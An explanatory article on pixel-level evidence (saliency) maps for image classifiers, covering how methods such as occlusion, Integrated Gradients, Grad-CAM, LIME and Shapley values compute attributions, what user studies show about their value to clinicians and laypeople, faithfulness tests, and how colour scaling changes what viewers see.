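# Pixel-level evidence maps: what people learn when an image classifier shows which pixels drove its decision

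## What is an evidence map, and what is it supposed to do for the person who sees it?

An evidence map is a picture, laid over or beside an image, that marks how much each pixel or region counted in an image classifier's decision about that image. An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a photograph or scan to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "husky" or "wolf", "healthy" or "diseased". Researchers also call the map a saliency map, a heatmap or an attribution map. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular photograph got its label. The map is meant to supply part of the reason by showing where in the image the evidence lay.

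A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph 512 pixels wide and 512 high consists of 786,432 of them, three for each pixel. The classifier passes these through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one number per class, the class score (or logit). A last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, write the classifier as a function f, the probability it gives to class c for an image x as f_c(x), and the map produced by an explanation method E as M_c = E(x, c). Each map concerns one chosen class, so the same photograph of a dog can have one map for "husky" and a different one for "shih-tzu". The number that the map holds for a pixel or region is its attribution, meaning its share in the class score or its influence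 on that score. Methods of computing attributions differ a good deal, but they all assign numbers to places in the image, which software then turns into colours, outlines or boxes.

Vision scientists also use the name "saliency map" for a map of where people's eyes tend to land first in a picture. Software can compute such a map from contrast, colour and edges, with no classifier involved. For a photograph of a lighthouse on a bare coast, a gaze map and an evidence map may both highlight the tower, but the gaze map would be the same even if the classifier had relied on the sea.

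### From the photograph to the diagnosis

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, built a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, and tested it with ophthalmologists. Their software crops a photograph of the back of the eye to 512 by 512 pixels. The classifier, a convolutional network called a sparse BagNet, divides the photograph into small overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels and gives each patch a number for the evidence of disease in it. The average of these numbers is the class score. To show the ophthalmologist the evidence behind the score, the software enlarges the grid of patch numbers to the size of the photograph and overlays it as colour, or draws boxes around up to twelve patches with the most evidence. The ophthalmologist then decides whether the patient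 has the disease.

Information can be lost at every step of this route, starting with the computation. The BagNet produces its map as an intermediate step in classification, so changing the patch numbers changes the score. Most classifiers have no such step, so a post-hoc method, one applied after training, has to reconstruct the attributions by a separate calculation, and the reconstruction may be wrong. Even the BagNet's map is incomplete, because a single number for a whole patch does not show which structure inside the patch produced it.

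How the evidence is drawn also affects what a person sees. In the retinal study, some boxes sat on regions where the coloured map looked empty because the colour scale did not make the positive evidence there visible. The limit of twelve boxes also left some lesions unmarked.

A box means that the patch raised the score for disease, but a clinician may well take it to mean that the patch contains a lesion. The two often coincide: in diseased eyes that three ophthalmologists had annotated by hand, 96% of the highlighted regions contained a lesion. But images that the classifier wrongly flagged as diseased had boxes too. Two clinicians examined 30 confident false alarms and typically found real anomalies in the boxes, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. Someone who checks the box and finds an anomaly can therefore still be wrong to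 conclude that the eye is diseased.

Finally, the person has to act on what the map shows. A clinician who had already spotted the microaneurysm saves at most a little time. Another may look at the map and not change their decision. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a working emergency department where 45 physicians received an accurate classifier's answers and heatmaps but did not change their diagnoses.

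### Who looks, and for what

Elisha and colleagues complain that the field has never agreed on what these maps are for. One reason is that very different people look at them. A developer wants to find faults, such as a network that has learned to recognise the snow behind a wolf rather than the wolf itself. An auditor has to approve or reject a classifier that somebody else built. A clinician has a patient to treat and cares about the network only as far as it affects that patient. A layperson may just want to know which bird is in the photograph and whether to believe the app that named it.

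Viewers also use evidence maps to answer questions the maps weren't computed to answer. In an example from Elisha and colleagues, fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but have no bearing on why the classifier answered "dog" rather than "cat". A viewer who sees highlighted fur without being told which classes were compared can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of such maps. At least 62% tested laypeople, mostly recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs, while 9% tested experts in the subject of the images and 6% tested experts in AI. Much of the evidence about viewers comes from paid laypeople looking at images of everyday objects.

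When interpreting a study, what counts as a right answer matters more than the viewer's profession. In a classifier-focused task, the person judges the classifier. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images, each with the classifier's answer and a map, then guessed the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps. A guess counted as right if it matched the classifier's output, even when that output was wrong. So a participant who had learned that the classifier associates snow with wolves would score by predicting "wolf" for a husky in the snow.

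In an image-focused task, the person judges the image, as the ophthalmologists did when they decided whether an eye was diseased, and their answer is checked against the truth about the image. The map that highlights the snow is much less useful here, because it shows nothing about the animal and can at most give the viewer a reason to disregard the classifier.

Müller counted 54% of the studies as classifier-focused and 40% as image-focused, with the rest covering both. The line between these categories is not sharp. Müller conceded that judging whether a word matches a piece of an image has the same structure as accepting or rejecting a classifier's label, but put the studies that used these tasks in different categories. Still, success at predicting a classifier is poor evidence that a map will help anyone name a bird, and experiments that use one to measure the other need to justify doing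 so.

### Measuring whether a map helps

In Müller's review, 78% of the studies measured accuracy, 15% measured the time people took, and 13% measured how often people agreed with the classifier. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the rate of agreement.

Suppose there are two classes and the classifier is right on a share p of the images. Let r be the share of its right answers that a person accepts, and w the share of its wrong answers that the same person accepts. With only two classes, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so

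accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

Suppose the classifier is right on 75% of the images (p = 0.75). A person who accepts 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones will be correct on 65% of the images. If a map only makes the classifier look more convincing, so that the person accepts 90% of both, the person's accuracy rises to 70%. The person is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong answers, has risen by ten percentage points. This map would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy, so researchers need to report agreement separately for right and wrong answers.

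Many studies ask for ratings instead. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a study in which 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps on a five-point scale against statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Such ratings are easy to collect, but a high one is not clearly good, since a map that exposes a faulty classifier ought to lower trust in it. Müller notes that people often rate explanations favourably without performing any better. In the medical literature, Ud Din and colleagues counted 33 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' trust or confidence, and 24 of them found that explanations raised it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong answers, and two of those found a benefit.

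Whatever the yardstick, the result depends on what the researchers compare the map with. People who see a map nearly always see the classifier's answer as well, and the answer alone may help them. The remedy is a prediction-only control, a condition in which people see the answer without any explanation. The retinal study had one. Six ophthalmologists graded photographs unaided, then with the classifier's answer and its confidence, then with the boxes added:

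| Condition | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 61.1% | 15.2 s |
| Classifier's answer and confidence | 75.8% | 15.9 s |
| Answer, confidence and boxes | 78.6% | 11.7 s |

Accuracy rose by 17.5 percentage points from the top row to the bottom row, but 14.7 of those points came with the classifier's answer alone, without the boxes. Djoumessi and colleagues describe the accuracy in the last two conditions as similar. (They had chosen the images so that the classifier was right on 75% of them, so a reader could have reached 75% by copying it.) Readers were about four seconds faster per image with the boxes. The study had only six readers, three of whom were among its authors, so even the gain in speed needs repeating elsewhere.

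Published work can credit the map with an improvement that came from the classifier's answer. Ud Din and colleagues list, among the positive effects of explanation on medical decisions, a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgeons' accuracy at grading brain tumours. Later in the same review, they report that the classifier's answer alone had already raised the surgeons' accuracy to 87.7%, and that adding the map brought no statistically significant improvement. In the experiment, *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans each with help from a classifier that was 88.0% accurate, so its answer alone had made them about as accurate as the classifier. Müller had to exclude several studies of people searching images for a target because their designs could not separate the benefit of the map from that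 of the classifier.

Any overlay, even a meaningless one, might make people look harder at the image, and a prediction-only control does not rule this out. Colin and colleagues controlled for it with another group, who saw an older kind of saliency map, computed from the image without reference to the classifier. In the second round of the husky task, this group correctly predicted the classifier's decision 61.0% of the time, compared with 66.2% for people who saw no map. Extra attention therefore does not explain why some genuine maps helped in that task.

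### Faithful or merely convincing

None of these measures establishes whether the map is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that writers on the subject had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, requires a faithful map to pick out all the regions that substantially influenced the output, and no others. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can convince people even when it is unfaithful or the classifier was wrong.

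If a classifier relied on the snow to identify the husky, a faithful map highlights the snow, even though that map looks broken and one highlighting the dog's face would look sensible. People who judge maps by eye can hardly avoid comparing them with what they would have looked at themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the classifier well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful would not need the explanation.

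This affects how to read many user studies. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants saw a photograph with its correct label and chose which of several heatmaps gave the "clearest and most accurate" explanation. They could not know which pixels the classifier had used, so their answers measure plausibility, even though the question asked about accuracy.

Testing whether a map is faithful requires running the classifier. In the most common test, deletion, software blacks out the pixels with the highest attributions, then more and more of the rest, and records how the probability of the predicted class falls. A small area under the resulting curve means the probability fell quickly, so the map found pixels the classifier depended on. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports this test for a classifier of hand signs. Over 200 images, the area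 was 0.081 when software deleted pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM, a popular post-hoc method, and 0.211 when it deleted them at random. This is decent evidence that the highlighted region mattered, but weaker evidence that the map was right in detail. Random order is easy to beat, and part of the fall may come from the strangeness of half-blackened photographs, which look nothing like ordinary training data. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for its intended use.

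A map's usefulness is also separate from its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that classifies text and highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlighting never shows what drove the decision, yet users would soon do better with it, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error. High faithfulness scores don't guarantee usefulness either. When Colin and colleagues compared six methods of making maps, the methods' scores on faithfulness tests did not predict which would help people anticipate the classifier's decisions.

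## How is a map computed, and what does a bright pixel mean?

Two evidence maps of the same photograph, for the same class and classifier, can look quite different without either being wrong, because the methods behind them measure different things. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, sort 13 common post-hoc methods into four families: some cover parts of the image and record the score, some compute gradients, some combine the network's internal feature maps, and some trace the attention inside a transformer. To compare them, let S(x) be the classifier's score for image x on the class being mapped.

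### Covering part of the image

Occlusion is the easiest method to follow. Software covers one patch of the photograph with a plain square, runs the classifier again and notes how far the class score has fallen. It then moves the square along until it has covered every part of the image. The attribution of region i is

a_i = S(x) − S(x with region i covered).

A region is bright in an occlusion map if covering it with a square lowers the classifier's score. The method needs only the classifier's output, so it also works when the classifier's inner workings are undisclosed. It requires running the classifier once for every position of the square.

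The result depends on the size of the square and on what fills it. Any fill can itself affect the score. For example, a black square on a photograph of the retina could resemble a dark lesion, so the score might rise when it should fall. Some researchers therefore fill the square with a blurred copy of the same region, which is closer to the ordinary photographs the network was trained on.

### Following the slope

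The gradient needs no covering. In a single backward pass through the network, software can calculate how fast the score would change if each number in the image changed slightly:

g_i = ∂S(x) / ∂x_i.

A colour pixel has three gradient values, one for each colour channel, and the map usually shows the largest absolute value. In a plain gradient map, a tiny change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot, up or down.

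The gradient at a pixel is the slope of the score, which can differ greatly from the pixel's contribution. Suppose the score equals one pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays at 1, an effect called saturation. If that pixel has a brightness of 2 in the photograph, the gradient is zero even though the whole score comes from that pixel.

Plain gradient maps also look like static. SmoothGrad reduces the static by averaging the gradients from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero at certain steps of the backward pass, which gives much crisper maps.

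Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring the slope at many points instead of one. It starts from a reference input x′, the "empty" image, which is often plain black, and fades the photograph in. At each stage of the fade, α runs from 0 (only the reference) to 1 (only the photograph), and the software takes the gradient there. It averages the gradients and multiplies by the difference between the photograph and the reference:

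IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα.

For the saturated pixel, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 during the first half of the fade and 0 during the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by the brightness of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole score. The attributions always add up in this way:

sum of all IG_i = S(x) − S(x′).

A bright pixel in this kind of map therefore accounts for a large share of the difference between the photograph's score and the reference's score. The map depends as much on the reference as on the photograph. Where a pixel has the same value in both, the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero, so with a black reference every black pixel gets an attribution of zero. The map will leave a black cat's fur blank even if the classifier recognises the cat by its fur.

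### Weighting the network's feature maps

Grad-CAM works on an intermediate stage of the network. The layers of a convolutional network produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Let A^k be the k-th feature map in the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient of the class score over all the cells of the grid:

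w_k = average over cells (i, j) of ∂S / ∂A^k_ij.

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

M = max(0, Σ_k w_k A^k).

An area is bright when the network found patterns there that, on average over the whole image, raise the class score. The last step of the computation removes evidence against the class.

The grid is coarse, often 7 by 7 cells for a photograph 224 pixels wide, so one cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. The soft edges of the red blobs come from this enlargement and contain no information about the classifier. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, the grid had 14 by 14 cells of 16 by 16 pixels, which was enough to find the hand but too coarse to separate the fingers. A cell's position is also only a rough guide to which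 pixels mattered, because each cell in a late layer depends on pixels well outside its own square.

### Hiding regions in combination

Covering one region at a time misses what regions do together. LIME divides the image into segments of similar colour or texture, makes many copies with a random selection of segments hidden, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits the simple formula

score ≈ b_0 + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2 + … ,

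where z_i is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Copies closer to the original photograph count for more in the fit. A bright segment is one whose presence raises the score according to this fitted formula, which may or may not describe the network well. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, point to a further weakness: LIME fixes its segments before the classifier runs at all, so if a segment lumps the dog together with the sofa, nothing later in the procedure can separate them.

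Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Here the regions of the image are the members. Let v(T) be the score when only the regions in the set T are visible, counted from the score of the fully hidden image. Software reveals the regions one after another and notes how much the score changes when region i appears. The Shapley value of region i is the average of that change over every possible order of revealing. In symbols, for n regions,

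φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over all sets T that leave out i. A bright region is one that raises the score a lot on average, over all the orders in which the regions could have appeared. Like the attributions of Integrated Gradients, Shapley values add up to the difference between the score of the photograph and the score of the empty image.

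Nine regions can be visible or hidden in 512 possible combinations. The exact calculation is infeasible for tens of thousands of pixels, so every Shapley map of a photograph is an approximation over groups of pixels. The popular SHAP software cuts the image into rectangles and keeps halving those with the highest attributions until it reaches its limit on classifier runs. ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, first merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into larger and larger regions and then splits those regions, so it reaches the object in fewer runs. Its maps follow the outlines of objects closely, but some of that match comes from the colours of the photograph and would be there whatever the classifier had learned.

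### Two regions, two answers

Two sound methods can give the same region different values. Suppose a classifier's score for "bird" is 2 when both the beak and the wing are visible and 0 otherwise. Covering either region lowers the score from 2 to 0, so occlusion gives each a value of 2. Shapley values instead average what a region adds over the two orders in which the regions can appear. The beak adds 0 if it appears first and 2 if it appears second, so its value is 1, as is the wing's.

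Now suppose either region alone is enough for a score of 2. Covering the beak changes nothing because the wing is still visible, and the reverse is also true, so occlusion gives both regions 0. In the Shapley calculation, the beak now adds 2 if it appears first and nothing if it appears second, and the same applies to the wing, so each region again gets 1.

| How the score works | Occlusion, each region | Shapley value, each region |
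|---|---|---|
| 2 only if both regions are visible | 2 | 1 |
| 2 if either region is visible | 0 | 1 |

The occlusion map in the bottom row is blank even though covering both regions would reduce the score to zero, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that neither region mattered. The Shapley map is the same in both rows. It shows that the two regions share the credit equally, but not whether covering one of them would change the score. If one writes the two rules as smooth formulas, 2ab and 2(a + b − ab) for beak a and wing b, the plain gradient agrees with occlusion, and Integrated Gradients with a black reference agrees with Shapley. All of these numbers are correct, but a viewer who doesn't know which method drew the map can't tell which one the brightness represents.

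### A classifier that computes the map first

All these methods work backwards from a finished score. The sparse BagNet, the retinal classifier of Djoumessi and colleagues, computes its class evidence map first, then averages the map to get the score. It moves a window of 33 by 33 pixels over the photograph in steps of eight pixels, and the number for each position depends only on the pixels inside the window.

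Take a tiny version with nine patches, whose evidence for disease is 9, 3, −3 and six zeros. The score is

(9 + 3 − 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 9 = 1.

If the score for "healthy" is 0, the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives disease a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Setting the 9 to zero lowers the average to 0 and the probability to 0.5. Setting the −3 to zero would raise the probability to about 0.79. In a BagNet map, a bright patch's number, divided by the count of patches, is added directly to the score. The map needs no reference input, and the two-region puzzle cannot arise between distant patches because the evidence from one cannot depend on the other.

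That still doesn't show what would happen if someone painted over the lesion. The windows overlap, so a pixel away from the edge lies in about 17 of them. Covering that pixel would change the evidence from all 17, and the original map doesn't contain the new values.

"Sparse" refers to the training. Besides penalising wrong answers, the training procedure adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in the evidence map:

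loss = classification error + λ Σ |A_ij|.

The penalty pushes weak evidence towards zero, so most of the map is empty and a few patches stand out. A larger λ gives an emptier map and, past some point, a worse classifier.

Djoumessi and colleagues compared the BagNet with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on the same photographs. For the BagNet, 96% of highlighted regions contained a marked lesion according to the paper's text, or 94.1% according to its table, compared with 65.6% for Guided Backpropagation applied to the ResNet. On five outside collections of images, the share ranged from 65.6% to 96.5% for the BagNet and from 0% to 33.6% for Guided Backpropagation. The lowest BagNet figure probably understates its precision, because annotators of that collection marked only two kinds of lesion. Within the original collection, the BagNet's share was lower for mild disease,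 where there is less to find, than for moderate disease (78.3% versus 97.0%).

These are strong results for location, but they measure how well the maps agree with doctors. The ResNet may have used regions without lesions, and if it did, a faithful map of it should score badly. The argument that the BagNet's maps are faithful rests on its architecture, and it would hold even if all the boxes were in the wrong places.

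The BagNet's design makes it less accurate than the ResNet. On the original test images, its accuracy was 90.6% against the ResNet's 91.4%, and it found 70.9% of diseased eyes against 76.5%. The gap in accuracy was wider on the largest outside collection, of 12,513 photographs, at 82.5% against 88.7%. A network that analyzes the retina in small windows also suits diseases with small lesions, and Djoumessi and colleagues warn that its maps may be poor explanations when damage covers much of the retina. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds a transformer to the BagNet and reports evidence maps that locate retinal lesions more precisely than the original's. For grading macular degeneration, a different eye disease, a version with larger windows did better.

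### Scrambling the classifier

The architecture of an ordinary network does not guarantee that a post-hoc map reflects what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed that, at a minimum, a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

They destroyed it in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer until nothing of the training remained. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. In both cases they compared the new maps with the originals, using networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and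 items of clothing.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Their maps hardly changed however many layers lost their weights. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier. A viewer would see the outline of a bird and mistake it for the network's evidence.

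With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of the network were randomised, but the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. The method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the photograph and the reference, so the photograph shows through even when the gradient is noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this multiplication, and the method then responded clearly to the randomisation. Displaying Integrated Gradients without signs may therefore show people a faint copy of the photograph.

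In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accepted the requirement but disputed the earlier results because the test images were too simple. If a handwritten digit is the only thing in the picture, a good map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may well do the same. They built tasks where the right answer was known and wasn't simply the object in the middle. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both halves for an untrained one.

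In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised how the randomisation test scores maps. The test rewards maps that change when the model's weights are randomised, and they proved that, by a standard measure of visual similarity, random static scores about as well as any map can. The plain gradient's good result may therefore be partly due to noise. They also showed that randomising weights from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. For example, if the untouched lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it. A faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation, but the test penalises the map for not changing there. When they instead scored methods by covering regions of the image and measuring the effect on the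 output, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking by randomisation.

Binder and colleagues make the stronger argument about rankings. The randomisation test can expose a method whose maps would be the same for any network, but a high score doesn't show that a method's maps are accurate. Researchers still use the test as a basic check. For the Bangla hand-sign classifier, Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform when the weights in the network's last stage were randomised. This result rules out little beyond the possibility that the maps only traced edges in the image.

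### What attributions cannot settle

Randomisation tests concern particular methods on particular networks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for the whole class of methods that are complete and linear, two properties that the methods' inventors had regarded as virtues. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score minus the average score over the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature receives the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties. Occlusion is not complete, because in the two-region example its attributions added up to 4 in one case and 0 in the other, when the score was 2.

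The theorem concerns a viewer who wants to know how the classifier would respond if one feature changed a little. Would the score rise or fall if this pixel were brighter? Would it react at all? Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates at which the viewer gets each of the two possible answers right, in the worst case over all classifiers that fit the description. Then for any way of reading the attributions,

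specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves equality. Someone who relies on the attribution alone has no guarantee of doing better than the coin.

If an image has only one pixel, completeness fixes that pixel's attribution at S(x) − S(x′), the difference between two scores. Two classifiers can have the same scores at x and x′ even though, at x, increasing the pixel's value raises one classifier's score and lowers the other's. The pixel gets the same attribution in both cases, so the attribution can't be used to determine which way the score would move. Linearity extends this construction to one pixel among many.

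The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that the reference lies partly outside the neighbourhood of x that the viewer cares about, which is nearly always true of a black image. The second is that the set of possible classifiers is rich enough that their behaviour near x doesn't really constrain their behaviour further away. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy this, but linear models do not, and for them attributions give correct answers. The theorem is a worst-case result, so networks trained on real photographs may be better behaved.

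Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods by training ten networks on each of three sets of small images and comparing the attributions for individual pixels with the network's actual response. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, and so did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. On tables of data such as credit records, the simpler methods often did much better. Single pixels are a hard case, and few people look at a heatmap to learn about one pixel, but the theorem extends to groups of features. For regions as well as pixels, a positive attribution does not mean that more of the feature would raise the score, and a zero attribution does not mean that the classifier ignores it.

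Their remedy is to test the classifier directly. Someone who suspects that a network relies on a watermark can alter the watermark and run the network again. For a watermark of ten pixels, and a network whose score cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to guarantee detecting a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. That is a lot of computing to check one suspicion.

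*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. In such cases, many equally good models rely on different features, so a faithful ranking must change from model to model. Neighbouring pixels are very strongly correlated, so two networks with the same accuracy may have different maps for the same photograph, and each map may be faithful to its own network.

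### Transformers, and models that read

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, which vision transformers have replaced in many uses since about 2021. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of patches, often 14 by 14, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others in proportions called attention weights. An extra classification token collects the information used to classify the image. After a few layers, the token for one patch contains information from all over the image, so its place in the grid is a weaker guide to where the evidence came from.

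The attention weights look like a ready-made explanation, and a method called attention rollout uses them directly. If A_L holds the weights in layer L, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, and I stands for the information that each token keeps from the layer before, then

R_L = ½ (A_L + I) R_{L−1}.

The map is the classification token's row in the final R. A patch is bright when strong attention weights connect it, layer by layer, to that token. The formula doesn't use the class score, so a photograph gets the same map for "husky" as for "wolf".

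Rollout does poorly in tests of faithfulness. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of each image one at a time, once starting with the brightest and once with the dimmest, and took the difference between the areas under the two curves. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, rollout scored 0.27. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the contributing units, scored 0.34, and the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.38. On a simpler task with two classes, rollout scored 0.15 and BiCAM scored 0.46.

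The older methods also run on transformers, but good results on convolutional networks don't reliably predict good results there. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks, one convolutional and seven of various transformer designs, and found that the rankings often changed from one network to another. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored best at locating objects on most of the networks when any point inside a box around the object counted as a hit. A stricter check against the object's exact outline showed that much of this lead came from counting points that were inside the box but off the object. On transformers where every patch attends to every other, their maps also changed too much when the image changed slightly. Rollout was stable but located objects badly, and it could not run on six of the seven transformer designs. As of August 2026, a method therefore has to be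 tested on the particular architecture it will be used with, and on more than one measure.

Some researchers change the classifier itself. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer built to produce patch-level maps. These maps changed markedly when its weights were randomized.

Vision-language models bring a different difficulty, because the "class" can be any phrase. A model such as CLIP turns the image and the phrase into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how closely they point in the same direction. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, show that if one enters "cat" for a photograph of a dog, the map will often light up the dog. They trace this to the overlap between the embeddings of the two words. If θ is the angle between them, and the map depends linearly on the embedding of the phrase, as it does at least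 approximately for many methods, then

map for "cat" = cos θ × map for "dog" + a remainder.

Among the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average value of cos θ was 0.59 and the smallest was 0.10, so some of the dog's map always appears in the cat's. The proposed remedy removes from the embedding of "cat" whatever it shares with a list of other words before computing the map. The resulting maps look right, but the model scored the photograph with the original embedding, which includes the shared part. If that part contributed to the score, the dog belonged in the map, and the cleaned map explains a different score from the one the model computed.

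The largest current systems write out a chain of reasoning about an image before they answer, so a map has to trace evidence through those words. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, studied this in two families of open models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. When existing methods ranked image patches and prompt words together, they often placed answer letters and punctuation above the part of the image the question was about. In one photograph, the evidence was in a police officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct influence on the answer alone. It rose to 51st when the strongest single path through the reasoning was followed, and to 2nd when all the paths were added up, because the cap had influenced intermediate words such as "wearing" and "badge".

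Their method, VTRACE, adds up all these paths, then divides the credit between image and text by hiding each in turn and applying the same Shapley formula as for the beak and the wing. On six sets of visual reasoning problems, it improved the average deletion score for image and text together by 18.0%. It improved the average score on the reverse test, which restores the highest-ranked parts first, by 7.1%. A bright patch here means that the patch made the whole written response, including the reasoning, more likely, so a viewer would need a different map to see why the model chose answer B rather than answer C.

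## How is the map drawn, and does the drawing change what people see?

The person who sets up the mapping software has to choose how large an attribution must be to look bright, what colour a negative one gets and how much of the photograph stays visible. Depending on these choices, the same attributions can look like a faint haze over the whole image or a crisp patch on a dog's face.

Müller found that most of the 68 studies in the review used heatmaps, while others used blurring, changes in brightness, clouds of pixels, segments, outlines or boxes. Only two of the studies varied how the map was drawn to test whether it mattered.

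### From numbers to colours

Software often divides every attribution in a map by the largest one, so the brightest point always has the value 1. If two photographs of dogs are mapped by occlusion, which measures how much the classifier's probability falls when part of the image is covered, the brightest point has the value 1 in both maps, even if the largest fall is much greater for one photograph than for the other.

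| Region | Photo A | Photo B | A divided by its maximum | B divided by its maximum | B on A's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Body | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Background | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Covering the head lowers the classifier's probability by 90 percentage points in photo A and nine in photo B, yet the two scaled maps are identical. A legend would show the difference to anyone who reads it, because full red would be labeled 0.9 beside map A and 0.09 beside map B. A shared scale, as in the last column, would make the difference obvious because B's map would be nearly blank, but viewers could then hardly see which part of photo B mattered most. A shared scale also makes sense only for maps from the same method and the same kind of score, since a gradient of 0.9 and a Shapley value of 0.9 are different quantities.

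Some software also subtracts the smallest attribution, which stretches even a nearly flat map over the full range of colours. If every attribution in a map lies between 0.50 and 0.51, the picture will still run from the darkest colour to the brightest.

Dividing by the maximum has another weakness, which is that one extreme pixel can darken everything else. If a single pixel has an attribution of 1 and the rest of the dog's face has 0.2, the face will hardly show. Clipping solves this by treating everything above a limit as equally bright. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe the usual choices with one rule. Let t be an attribution already scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let p₀ and p₁ be two cut-offs. Then

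brightness = 0 if t ≤ p₀,

brightness = (t − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀) if t lies between the cut-offs,

brightness = 1 if t > p₁.

With p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.25, the face's displayed value rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the face becomes easy to see. The extreme pixel stays at 1, so the viewer can no longer tell that its attribution was five times as large as the face's.

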